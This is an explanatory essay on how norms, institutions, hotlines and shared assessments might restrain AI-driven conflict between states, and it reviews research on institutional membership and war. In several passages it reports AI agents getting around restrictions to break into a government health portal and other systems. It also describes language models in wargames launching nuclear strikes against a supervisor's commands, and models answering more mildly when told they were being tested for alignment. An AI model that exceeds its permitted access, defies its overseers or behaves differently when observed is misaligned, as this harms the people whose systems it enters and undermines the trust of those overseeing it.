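# Restraining AI-driven conflict between states through shared norms, institutions and information

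## What does it mean to restrain AI conflict through a network?

AI conflict risk is the chance that the development, use or failure of AI systems causes or worsens armed or serious cyber conflict between states. For example, a government may misread what another country's software has done, automated systems may react to one another faster than people can intervene, or a state that expects a rival to pull ahead may act early. No single treaty covers this risk, and governments have instead begun to rely on expectations about military conduct, hotlines, shared technical assessments, and international bodies whose work overlaps. The hope is that many such modest links, none decisive alone, can together prevent some of the conflicts that AI might otherwise cause.

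A hypothetical case shows what the parts of the network are for. A company in one country uses an AI agent, a program that carries out a long task by itself, to collect figures on health spending. The agent reaches a hospital's computer system in another country, gets around a restriction and carries on. The hospital's technicians see an intruder and disconnect part of the system, and surgeons have to postpone operations. By evening the hospital's national government knows that the traffic came from a rival state, and it has a few hours to decide whether that state has attacked it. A milder version happened between allies in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into files on an Australian government statistics portal, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) recounts.

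The ministers have at least three possible explanations. The agent may have strayed from its instructions without anyone knowing, a criminal may have been running it, or an intelligence service may have sent it, expecting everyone to blame the machine. The traces on the hospital's computers could look much the same in all three cases. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Channel 4 News for *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) that if an American agent hacks a Chinese website, or the reverse, each side needs a channel for convincing the other that nobody intended it. Retaliating on a guess is also dangerous. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* points out that if a government responds with AI-enabled military platforms, those platforms could fail too, and the crisis could escalate.

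### Norms, institutions and exchanges of information

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is written into law. Two norms would help the ministers. If both countries expected states to keep their cyber operations away from hospitals, an accident would be the more likely explanation from the start. And if both expected a government to quickly admit when a company on its soil has caused an intrusion, the lack of a call would be a bad sign.

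In *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, the political scientist Martha Finnemore (2017) uses the standard academic definition of a norm, "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". Because the expectation must be collective, a government cannot create a norm by announcing one. In Finnemore's account, American complaints about commercial cyber espionage did not amount to a norm, and one began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on. States may conform to a norm they dislike, just as people wear neckties without liking them, because they want to keep their standing in a group they belong to.

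Finnemore also separates norms from principles. "Hospitals deserve protection" is a principle, since it leaves open who must do what. "A government that learns of an intrusion from its territory warns the other government the same day" would be a norm, provided the governments involved held that expectation. Negotiators often find principles easier to agree on because they leave room to fudge the obligations. Law differs from both. Inside a country, courts and police can enforce a norm that legislators have made into law, but enforcement between states is weak, and Finnemore notes that many governments have signed human rights treaties that they decline to carry out.

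An institution is a standing body or set of rules through which states meet, decide or exchange information. The definition is deliberately wide. Keohane (1988), in *International Institutions*, requires only that the rules be lasting and connected, give the participants roles, limit conduct and shape expectations. The rules need not be written down. The British constitution, one of Keohane's examples of a very strong institution, consists mainly of unwritten rules. In the hospital case, the roles matter most. An institution would have settled beforehand which office calls which, what counts as an incident, and who investigates afterwards. Without one, officials spend the first hours working out whom to call. States don't have to be friendly to share an institution. Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which each side's policies already suit the other. In cooperation they do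 not, and each side adjusts its conduct on condition that the other does too. An institution can also serve conflict, as a military alliance does.

The remaining tool is an exchange of information. For AI accidents, its simplest form is an incident channel, a direct line for one government to warn another of a serious AI incident. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up such a line, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. The company's government could use the line to report which agent was involved, who was running it, what it had been told to do and whether it had stopped.

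Hotlines and advance notice are examples of confidence-building measures, which are arrangements that lower the chance that states misread each other. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the Cold War and gives as examples observers at military exercises, data on troop movements and rules for how rival navies behave when they meet. For the large general-purpose models behind today's AI products, it proposes crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published documents on what a model can do and how it failed in testing, marks that identify AI-generated content, joint testing and crisis exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. Many such measures are voluntary, so states can agree on them more quickly than on treaties but can also abandon them more easily.

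Most of these measures depend on what a state or company chooses to disclose. Verification means checking whether a state is keeping a promise, for instance by sending inspectors or flying over its territory.

In practice, proposals combine these tools. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing forum in which American and Chinese officials would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, work out how to notify each other, and review each incident together. The forum would be an institution, and the notifications would be an exchange of information. A norm might develop from the agreed definitions and repeated reviews, though nobody can create one by decree.

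### Points and links

The points in this network are states, companies and international bodies, and the links are agreements, memberships and reporting lines. In practice, news has to get from whoever has it to whoever needs it. In the hospital case, the company notices that its agent has strayed and tells its own government. That government uses the incident channel to tell the hospital's government, which tells the hospital. If one link is missing, the warning may arrive late or in the wrong place. OpenAI sent its notice of the Australian breach to a public-facing mailbox about three months after the event, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

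Scholars call the institutional part of such a network a regime complex, meaning several overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no single body above them. Keohane and Victor (2011) applied the term to climate policy in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, where they found a loosely coupled set of specific regimes rather than an integrated one. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applied the term to AI and expected such a complex to build scientific understanding, set standards, spread the benefits of AI, and promote collective security. Spreading the benefits has the least to do with war, though it may give poorer countries a reason to take part.

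On the military side, the network includes United Nations talks on autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. It also includes REAIM, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which governments held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. Neither has authority over the other. This division leaves gaps, because the UN talks take place under a convention on particular weapons, and Shoker and colleagues observed in 2023 that many AI applications are not obviously weapons. The agent in the hospital network is one example. People disagree about whether a single central institution would do better.

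The members of the network have very different things to offer. Governments command armies, while private firms build most of the leading models. Technical institutes supply testing methods, and both the United States and China have such institutes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Shanghai AI Lab runs its own evaluations for extreme risks, and a cofounder of the American developer Anthropic called the results similar to his company's. Unofficial dialogues, which diplomats call Track 2, bring together academics, business leaders and civil-society groups from rival countries. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* describes these dialogues as valuable but no substitute for talks between governments.

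| Actor | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI powers (United States, China) | What their own forces and agencies have ordered; intelligence on the rival | Armed forces and cyber units; laws that bind their AI companies |
| Middle powers (such as Britain, India, Australia) | What happens on their own networks | Access to their markets; their own laws; invitations to summits they host |
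| UN bodies | The stated positions of nearly all governments; expert advice | Agendas, meetings and draft texts, with little power to compel |
| AI companies | How their models behave; test results; records of what an agent did | Whether to release a model or stop an agent; often, whom to warn and when |
| Technical institutes | How to test for dangerous abilities | Test methods and published findings |
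| Unofficial dialogues | How experts on the other side see the risks | Ideas and personal contacts; no binding decisions |

The same people seldom have both the knowledge and the control needed to restrain a conflict. The company can read the agent's records and switch the agent off, but it cannot call off a retaliatory strike. The ministers who can do that do not have the records.

### Why states fight when both would lose

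Wars kill people and cost money, so for almost any dispute there should be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this the central puzzle. He argues that an explanation of a war must show what kept the two sides from reaching such a settlement, and that showing a government had something to gain from the war is not enough. Fearon leaves aside leaders who act irrationally and leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer the harm, though he thinks the second group is very important in practice. For governments that do weigh the losses from war, he finds two explanations that hold up.

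One is private information, which is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve and its rival does not. States can't simply resolve this by talking, because a state in a dispute can gain by misrepresenting itself, usually as stronger or more determined than it is, and its rival therefore discounts what it hears. The hospital case has the same problem, except that the private information is about intentions. The company's government may know that no one ordered the intrusion, but a government that had ordered it would say the same thing.

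The other is a commitment problem, in which states would gain from a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. No higher authority enforces their bargains, so each must consider what the other will want to do once circumstances change. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise restraint, but it will have less reason to keep that promise after the shift, so its rival may prefer to fight before then. Better information does not solve this problem. In Powell's reading, Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to grant it. Fearon also allowed that states might fight over things that cannot be divided, but Powell argues that these disputes are commitment problems too.

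The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to a race for AI far more capable than people. It concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds such AI, mainly because of commitment problems. That conclusion depends heavily on the leading state's advantage being as sudden and decisive as its rival fears.

Armament itself can also create fear. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy between the world wars. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet inevitably threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. In the AI case, the hospital's government might permit its defensive agents to probe foreign networks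 for the next intruder, and the other country would then find foreign agents probing its networks. Jervis adds that vulnerability makes the dilemma worse, because a state that could not survive being cheated may have to act on the first ambiguous sign, when a more secure state could wait.

Fearon objects that the security dilemma does not explain war by itself, since two frightened states could still strike a bargain. The objection seems right, but the dilemma still makes a bargain harder to reach. Fear and new weapons give each state more to hide and make the other's promises harder to believe, which worsens both of the problems Fearon identifies.

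### Matching the tools to the causes

Exchanges of information are meant to address the problem of private information. Shoker and colleagues write that a hotline can help to clarify "who" or "what" was responsible for an escalation. But states have an incentive to lie, so a call is most useful when it comes with something hard to fake, such as the agent's complete records or an offer to let outside experts examine the model.

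Institutions mainly help with commitment problems. States that expect to meet again, and to need each other's cooperation on other matters, have something to lose by cheating, and an institution that can verify promises shortens the time in which a state can benefit from cheating. This works less well against the sudden shifts of power that worry Powell, because a state that expects to need nobody's cooperation soon has little to lose by cheating.

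Norms are most useful against the security dilemma. When states broadly agree on what is normal, a defensive step within those bounds causes less alarm, and a step outside them is a clearer warning. According to Jervis, anything that leads each side to expect more cooperation from the other makes cooperation more likely. Norms are weakest where the same tool serves both attack and defence, because an observer cannot tell from the activity alone which purpose it serves. An agent that searches networks for weaknesses is one such tool.

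Jervis also suggests reducing the harm a state suffers when a rival cheats, which requires no agreement with that rival. If a hospital can fall back on paper records and a clean copy of its data, its government has days to find out what happened.

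## How could AI lead states into conflict?

AI could lead states into conflict in at least five ways. Automated systems could escalate an exchange out of control, a government could misread an accident, or fear of a rival's lead could prompt an early strike. A government could also misjudge how strong AI has made its rival, and AI could give weaker states and armed groups abilities that pull larger powers into their wars. The evidence for these risks is uneven. AI agents have already entered foreign systems without permission, but the early-strike risk is supported only by theory and simulations.

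### Decisions too fast for people to check

If one state's defensive software detects an intrusion and disables the foreign server it came from, the other state's software may treat this as an attack and retaliate. Each step may follow rules that ministers approved months earlier, yet several exchanges can take place before anyone in either government reviews them. This can happen even if the systems are not fully automatic, because an officer with two minutes and one recommended option may approve it without being able to judge it.

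In the past, people caught many of the errors made by early-warning systems. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. Staff had to assess each alarm before ruling it out. Kempkey and colleagues argue that crisis management in the Cold War depended on having hours to decide, and that AI may cut those hours to seconds. They acknowledge that AI could also improve early warning, which would restore some of that time.

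Escalation is easiest to interrupt where a system gets permission to act. A norm requiring a person to approve any response that reaches into another country would force a pause between exchanges. Part of such a norm exists for nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use these weapons. Those commitments do not cover the software that prepares assessments and options for leaders.

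### Language models in simulated crises

To find out what such software might recommend, researchers have put language models, the systems behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary states. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes an early and much-cited experiment. Eight simulated nations, all run by the same model, chose among 27 actions over 14 turns, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, with ten runs of each combination. Every model escalated at the start, none significantly de-escalated later, and all built up their armed forces. Models with safety training rarely chose nuclear attacks. Such attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario, and GPT-4 never chose one. A version of GPT-4 without that training chose them about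 7% of the time.

Those models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results that Xu and colleagues obtained in 2025 from 12 later models, including nuclear strikes launched in defiance of a supervisor's commands.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because a random accident built into the game raised a lesser nuclear choice to the maximum. The models had eight ways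 to make concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and never used them. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Time limits seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against other models but won 75% of its games with a deadline, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. Payne cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario. The result also supports the worry about machine speed only indirectly, because a deadline for winning a war is different from having seconds to react.

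Nuclear use looks far rarer in the results of Jensen and colleagues. They asked eight models about 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, varying the state in question and some of the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, whereas its predecessor had used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games in Payne's study.

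Part of this gap arises because each of Payne's games gave the models many chances to use nuclear weapons. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and both players made a choice each turn. If every choice carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found, and the choices were independent, a little under half of such games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting. Payne's models faced an opponent that hit back and could defeat them, while those in the benchmark answered isolated multiple-choice questions.

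For a government taking advice from a model, inconsistent answers may be a bigger problem than the average answer. When Jensen and colleagues put the same escalation question to a model five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24%, the model picked a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. A minister who asks only once cannot tell whether the model would answer differently on another attempt. Models also threatened or used nuclear weapons more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%), though this difference may partly reflect the two states' real policies.

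Few studies compare models' choices with people's. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models', although they cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices that groups of students had received in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of decisions in the opening round, but in only 16% to 33% in the second. Both students and models moved to more severe actions as the exercises went on, so the models were not uniquely prone to escalate, although students are a weak stand-in for a cabinet.

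The models may also behave differently because they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, in 32 versions of a scenario. The average was 20.7. It fell to 7.3, with a drop for every model, when the question began with a sentence stating that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. The added sentence also changed which factor affected the answers most. For 17 of the models it had been the chance of success, but with the sentence it was civilian casualties for 12. A reassuring score in a safety test may therefore be a poor guide to the advice a defence ministry would get.

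These games show that a language model's advice can change sharply with a deadline, a country's name or one extra sentence. If two rival governments both rely on such advice, neither can easily predict what the other will be advised to do. The games do not measure how likely real governments are to fight, because ministers answer to allies, parliaments and generals, and can ask for more time or better information, which most of the games did not allow.

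### Misjudging a rival's strength

AI makes it harder for states to judge each other's military strength, because so much of the strength it adds is in software. A government can photograph missile silos from orbit, but not a better targeting program, which may run on the same computers as the old one. Two states may therefore hold very different views of who would win a war between them. As in Fearon's account of private information, the state that underrates its rival demands too much in a dispute and the rival refuses, each expecting the other to give way.

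Players in Payne's games made errors of this kind, though more about a rival's willingness to fight than about its strength. In one game, Claude had a commanding lead in territory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a far more serious nuclear threat and won. When models across the tournament underestimated an opponent's next move, they were off by 135 to 179 points on average on the 1,000-point scale. In open-ended games, other models learned to count on GPT-5.2's restraint, and it lost every game against them despite having the larger nuclear force.

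Information can interrupt this process before either side makes its demands. Technical institutes could publish comparable tests of what each country's models can do, or run tests together. The results would reduce disagreement about each side's strength, but they would not show how far a government is prepared to go. Governments also have reasons to hide military abilities that would lose their value once a rival knew about them.

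### An accident taken for an attack

This route, which the hospital case follows, has the best real-world evidence. In 2026 its early steps happened several times.

In mid-July an AI agent intruded into Hugging Face, a public repository of open-source AI. The intrusion went undetected for about a week, according to timelines from OpenAI and independent investigators summarised in Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents accessing external systems.

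In the Australian case, OpenAI's agent entered non-public areas of a government portal, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which provides statistics on the national health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*, which dates the event to 18 June. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, but most other reports say June. The portal held aggregate figures, and officials found no sign that the agent had reached personal records.

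OpenAI knew of the activity in August, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, and told Australia on 10 September through the general mailbox already mentioned. KBIA reports that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing with the company on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two days later. Counting from 18 June, the warning took 12 weeks and an adequate explanation nearly 14, whereas ministers in a crisis between rival states might have only hours to act.

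Australia's agencies did not detect the AI agent's breach. This was a security failure, but it also meant that nobody could misread the breach before the company responsible reported it and described the weakness the agent had found. The risk of conflict was also lower because Australia is an American ally and the data were not very sensitive. The government responded with an inquiry, including into possible criminal charges. A similar breach would be dangerous if a rival state's technicians found traces of it before anyone had told them what happened.

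Even then, a call may not settle the matter. In Payne's games, a random accident sometimes replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Several times, the affected player planned to exploit the accident, for example by using its new reputation for recklessness to hold on to territory. A government might be tempted to do the same after a real accident, so its rival has reason to distrust it whether it apologizes or stays silent.

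The link between the company and the government that has to decide on a response is therefore the one to strengthen. Same-day notice and an incident channel would help, but companies must first agree on what to report. In a statement quoted by Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI said the industry did not yet have a clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by its models.

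### Fear of a decisive lead

A government that strikes early to stop a rival's AI programme must believe that advanced AI will bring a decisive military advantage, that the rival will have it first, and that no promise of restraint would hold afterwards. It must also believe that attacking now could keep the rival from gaining that advantage, with consequences it could bear. If any of these beliefs is false, the argument for striking fails, though a frightened government may not examine each one.

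Payne built this fear into some of the games by pitting a rising power against a declining one. In every such game, players reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. But the instructions supplied much of the motive, which weakens this evidence. One player's reasoning refers to the scenario's own statement that "this opportunity may not come again". The games show that language models can follow the logic of preventive war when someone sets it out for them, but not how often real leaders would find it convincing. An adviser that readily follows this logic could make a nervous leader more confident.

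Shared technical assessments can help states judge how fast a rival's abilities are growing and how large its lead is. If tests show steady growth and a small lead, the case for acting this year is weaker, but if they show a sudden jump, they could make matters worse. Doubt about whether a rival will keep its promises is Powell's commitment problem, and it calls for an institution that can verify limits on both sides, even after the balance of power has changed. Some strategists would instead rely on the threat of sabotage to keep any state from racing ahead.

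### Weaker states and armed groups

Research on AI and war deals mostly with the great powers, on the assumption that other conflicts matter far less as a source of catastrophe. Kempkey and colleagues question this assumption. They ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states could be at least a tenth as important as great-power war. They argue only that a large gap should not be assumed, and do not estimate its size. They think such conflicts can draw in the great powers, increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and make people more likely to lose control of advanced AI systems, though they consider this last effect speculative.

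Their main model of how a small war becomes a large one multiplies four factors:

P(great-power war) = rate of smaller wars × share that great powers join on opposing sides × share that then escalate × (1 − share that the powers defuse)

The paper writes the left-hand side as a probability given that a smaller war has begun. Since the rate of smaller wars is already one of the factors, the product is easier to understand as how often great-power wars would start this way.

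A serious objection is that the Cold War had dozens of proxy wars, and none led to direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high but leaders kept managing it, sometimes barely. They point to the false alarms, and to research on 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally, where the commitment failed to prevent escalation 41.4% of the time. If they are right, the last factor matters most. If rivals defuse 99 out of 100 dangerous confrontations and AI lowers that to 97, the risk of direct war triples even if proxy wars become no more frequent. But the absence of direct war is also what we would expect if the danger had been low all along, and the near misses are only indirect evidence that it wasn't.

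Proxies can also restrain escalation, because they let a great power pursue limited aims while denying involvement. Kempkey and colleagues note that Russia's use of proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 kept the conflict below the level of direct confrontation, and that it escalated when Russia abandoned that approach in 2022. They conclude that AI is "somewhat likely" to make this path to great-power war more dangerous, but that the increase may be small.

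The war in Ukraine also shows how military technology spreads. Kempkey and colleagues describe how battlefield lessons, joint drone production and the trade in components have tied China, Russia, Iran and North Korea into a military-technological community that did not exist before the war. Armed groups may be learning from the war too. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with 260 more in the first half of 2023. Journalists have reported that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to get drone training, although the attacks had multiplied well before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that human skill, not AI, has spread to such groups so far. This evidence makes it plausible that AI-guided weapons will spread the same way, but it does not show that they already have.

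This chain could be interrupted at two points. The first is the supply of weapons and software. A norm against arming non-state groups with AI-enabled systems could slow the spread, though it would do little about models that anyone can download. The second is when a local incident involves the forces of two great powers. If an autonomous drone supplied by one of them hits the other's ship, the two governments need a quick way to find out who launched it and on whose orders. A direct line between them would provide one, even if neither could control its local ally.

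## Are states with more shared institutions less likely to fight?

States with more shared institutions are probably slightly less likely to fight, but the evidence is weaker than the idea's long history might suggest. *Kantian Dynamics Revisited* (2016), a review and re-analysis of this research, notes that some studies link shared memberships to fewer disputes, some link them to more, and some find no link. The peaceful effects look stronger for organisations that can act on a dispute, and for states connected through many third parties. This research mostly covers trade bodies, river commissions, military pacts and similar institutions, and almost none of it is about AI.

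### Counting shared memberships

Researchers usually list pairs of states and record for each year whether the two had a militarised dispute, meaning that one government threatened, displayed or used military force against the other. France and Germany in 1960 are one observation, and the same pair in 1961 is another. The researchers then count the intergovernmental organisations that both states belonged to. These are lasting bodies that three or more governments set up by agreement, with a secretariat and regular meetings.

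A comparison of states with more and fewer shared institutions has to account for trade, democracy, distance and military power. Neighbours, for example, tend to share more institutions than distant states do, but they also fight more often, so a raw comparison could wrongly suggest that shared institutions make conflict more likely.

The best-known early result comes from Russett, Oneal and Davis (1998), in *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*. The title refers to Immanuel Kant's 1795 proposal that peace would rest on representative government, trade and international law. The study's 19,752 observations cover 1950 to 1985 and include only pairs of states that shared a border or contained a major power. The average pair had 33 organisations in common.

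Two neighbours that were average in other respects had an estimated 9.3% chance of a dispute in any year. With one standard deviation more shared memberships, or roughly 17 more organisations as calculated from the published figures, the chance was 7.2%, a fall of 23%. It was 6.1% if both states were instead full democracies, and 5.8% if they instead had more trade and a stronger upward trend in trade. With all these changes together, it was 2.6%.

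On these estimates, sharing membership of one more organisation would lower the risk only from 9.3% to about 9.2%. The finding is about dense networks that took decades to build, so it gives little reason to expect much from any one new body.

Russett and colleagues list six ways in which organisations might help prevent conflict: punishing states that break norms, mediating, passing on information, helping states find common interests, spreading norms, and building a shared identity. NATO's secretary-general, for instance, helped mediate between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus in 1967. But a count of memberships cannot show which mechanism is operating, because it gives a fisheries commission the same weight as NATO.

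### A result that changes sign

Later researchers changed the sample or the method and often got a different answer. Hafner-Burton and Montgomery (2006), in *Power Positions*, used 149,403 observations of pairs of states from 1885 to 1992, without restricting the sample to neighbours and major powers. Pairs with more shared memberships had slightly more disputes in four of their models and slightly fewer in two others, one of which counted only the first year of each dispute while the other used a different statistical technique. Hafner-Burton and Montgomery doubt that the raw count of shared memberships means much.

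Even studies that make the same kind of adjustment have reached opposite results. Two states that fought last year are more likely to fight this year, so researchers often adjust for how long a pair has been at peace. When Russett and colleagues did this, the benefit of shared organisations became statistically stronger. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) also adjusted for time since the last conflict but, according to Hafner-Burton and Montgomery, found more conflict between states that shared more memberships.

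States that join more organisations might plausibly have more disputes, because a state that is active all over the world has more interests to defend and more occasions to clash with others. Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom (2004) tried to account for this by controlling for the number of diplomatic missions a state sent or received. When they treated all organisations alike, they found no significant link between membership and peace.

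In their work, an organisation's effect depended on how capable and cohesive it was. A body with real powers, whose members want broadly similar things, can restrain a dispute between two of them, while one that only holds meetings or has deeply divided members is much less able to. This may help explain why the simple count gives such erratic results, since most organisations have few powers and many have nothing to do with security.

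Shannon, Morey and Boehmke (2010), in *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration*, also separated organisations by what they do, but studied how long disputes lasted, using data from 1950 to 2000. They corrected for selection, because two states that enter a dispute despite sharing many organisations may be unusually determined to fight. After that correction, pairs with more shared memberships still had shorter disputes. Organisations designed to ease commitment problems shortened disputes, while those that could reduce private information had no effect on their length.

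This result is awkward for anyone who hopes to restrain conflict mainly by exchanging information. One possible explanation is that fighting reveals who is stronger and more determined, so an organisation has less information to add. Fighting does not make promises credible in the same way, so states still need somebody to guarantee them. If so, information could matter more before a dispute starts, which a study of dispute length does not cover.

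### A network of five states

A count of shared memberships covers only the two states being compared, while network studies also include the memberships of all the other states. Suppose that five states, A to E, belong to five organisations between them. A, B and C share a trade body and a security forum. D and E share a river commission and a development bank. C and D share a fisheries commission. The last three bodies have only two members each, too few to meet the usual definition of an intergovernmental organisation, but small numbers keep the arithmetic short. The table shows how many bodies each pair has in common.

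| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 2 | – | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | – | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 2 | 3 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

A direct tie is a membership that two states share. A and B have two direct ties, and A and D have none. An indirect tie runs through a third state. A and D each share a membership with C, so C could carry a message or mediate between them. A can reach E only through both C and D.

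Centrality measures how well connected a state is. The simplest version adds up a state's direct ties, as in the last column, where C has the highest total, 5. Hafner-Burton and Montgomery call this total prestige. Another version, betweenness, counts how often a state lies on the shortest route between two others. C lies on four such routes (A–D, A–E, B–D and B–E), D lies on three, and the other states lie on none.

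A cluster is a group of states with more ties among themselves than chance would predict. Here the clusters are A, B and C on one side and D and E on the other. Researchers measure how sharply a network divides in this way by its modularity:

modularity = share of ties inside clusters − share expected by chance

Eight of the network's nine ties lie inside a cluster, a share of 0.89. The nine ties have 18 ends, 13 belonging to A, B and C and 5 to D and E. If the ends were paired at random, the expected share inside clusters would be (13/18)² + (5/18)², or 0.60. Modularity is the actual share minus the expected share, or 0.29.

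If the fisheries commission closed, no tie would cross the divide and modularity would rise to 0.38. If A and B joined the commission instead, modularity would fall to 0.16.

However, a lower modularity score does not always mean that rivals have moved closer together. If A, B and C set up a third body for themselves, modularity falls from 0.29 to 0.25, even though no state has formed a new tie with D or E. The score falls because the larger bloc now accounts for so many of the ties that most of them would fall inside it by chance alone.

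Hafner-Burton and Montgomery instead group states whose ties to all other states are similar. For each pair, they add up the differences between the two states' ties to every third state. A and B differ by 0, because each has two ties to C and none to D or E. A and E differ by 6. This method produces the same two groups here, but in other networks it could put two states in one cluster even if they don't share any organisation.

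These measures lead to different expectations about the same pair. By direct ties, A and B should be the least likely to fight, along with the other pairs that share two bodies. By prestige, A and B may be at some risk of fighting, because they are equals and neither has an obvious reason to give way. A's direct ties to D and E are equal, but its indirect ties to D are stronger, which suggests that A is less likely to fight D than E.

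### Position, third parties and clusters

The equality of A and B matters because difference in prestige had the largest effect of the three network measures in *Power Positions*. The baseline chance of a dispute was 0.24% a year, much lower than Russett and colleagues found, because most pairs in the wider sample were distant and had little to fight about. The chance was 0.29% for pairs with equal prestige and 0.06% for pairs with the largest difference. The risk was higher if the pair included a state from a very large cluster. When Hafner-Burton and Montgomery combined the extremes, the most dispute-prone type of pair was ten times as likely to have a dispute as the least.

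They suggest that both sides expect others to support the more prestigious state, so the weaker one settles before anyone threatens force. This is possible, but they also gave reasons to expect the opposite, and drew part of their theory from research on aggression among schoolchildren. They used the data to choose between rival predictions, so the result needs to be confirmed on new data. Organisations can also create rivalries rather than calm them, which the simple count would miss.

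The research on indirect ties is more encouraging for weak organisations. Dorussen and Ward (2008) argue in *Inter Governmental Organizations and the Kantian Peace* that an organisation may contribute most by creating contacts through which other states can intervene in a developing conflict. Using data from after the Second World War, they find that indirect links matter and partly replace direct diplomatic ties. The organisations did not need a security role. In the five-state example, the fisheries commission might therefore help A and D even though A has never joined it.

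Greenhill and Lupu (2011), in *Clubs of Clubs*, studied how organisations divide states into clusters. In a 2017 article, they found that pairs of states more deeply embedded in the wider network were less likely to fight. Once they accounted for the clusters of organisations to which two states belonged, the number of shared memberships no longer had a pacifying effect. Shared memberships may have seemed to reduce conflict in earlier studies because their number partly reflected this deeper embedding.

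Defence cooperation agreements offer a closer test of security cooperation. In these agreements, two governments set rules for activities such as joint exercises, training, weapons research, arms purchases and the exchange of classified information but, unlike traditional allies, do not promise to defend each other. Kinne (2018), in *Defense Cooperation Agreements and the Emergence of a Global Security Network*, counts nearly a thousand in force and finds that signatories hold more joint exercises and have fewer militarised disputes.

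Kinne also finds that governments use the network to choose partners, because a state's existing agreements help others judge whether to trust it. In later research, which he discusses in *Five Questions on Defense Cooperation Agreements* (2025), he studies how the agreements surrounding a pair of states affect whether their own agreement works. But if governments sign with states they already trust, some of the peace between signatories may predate their agreements.

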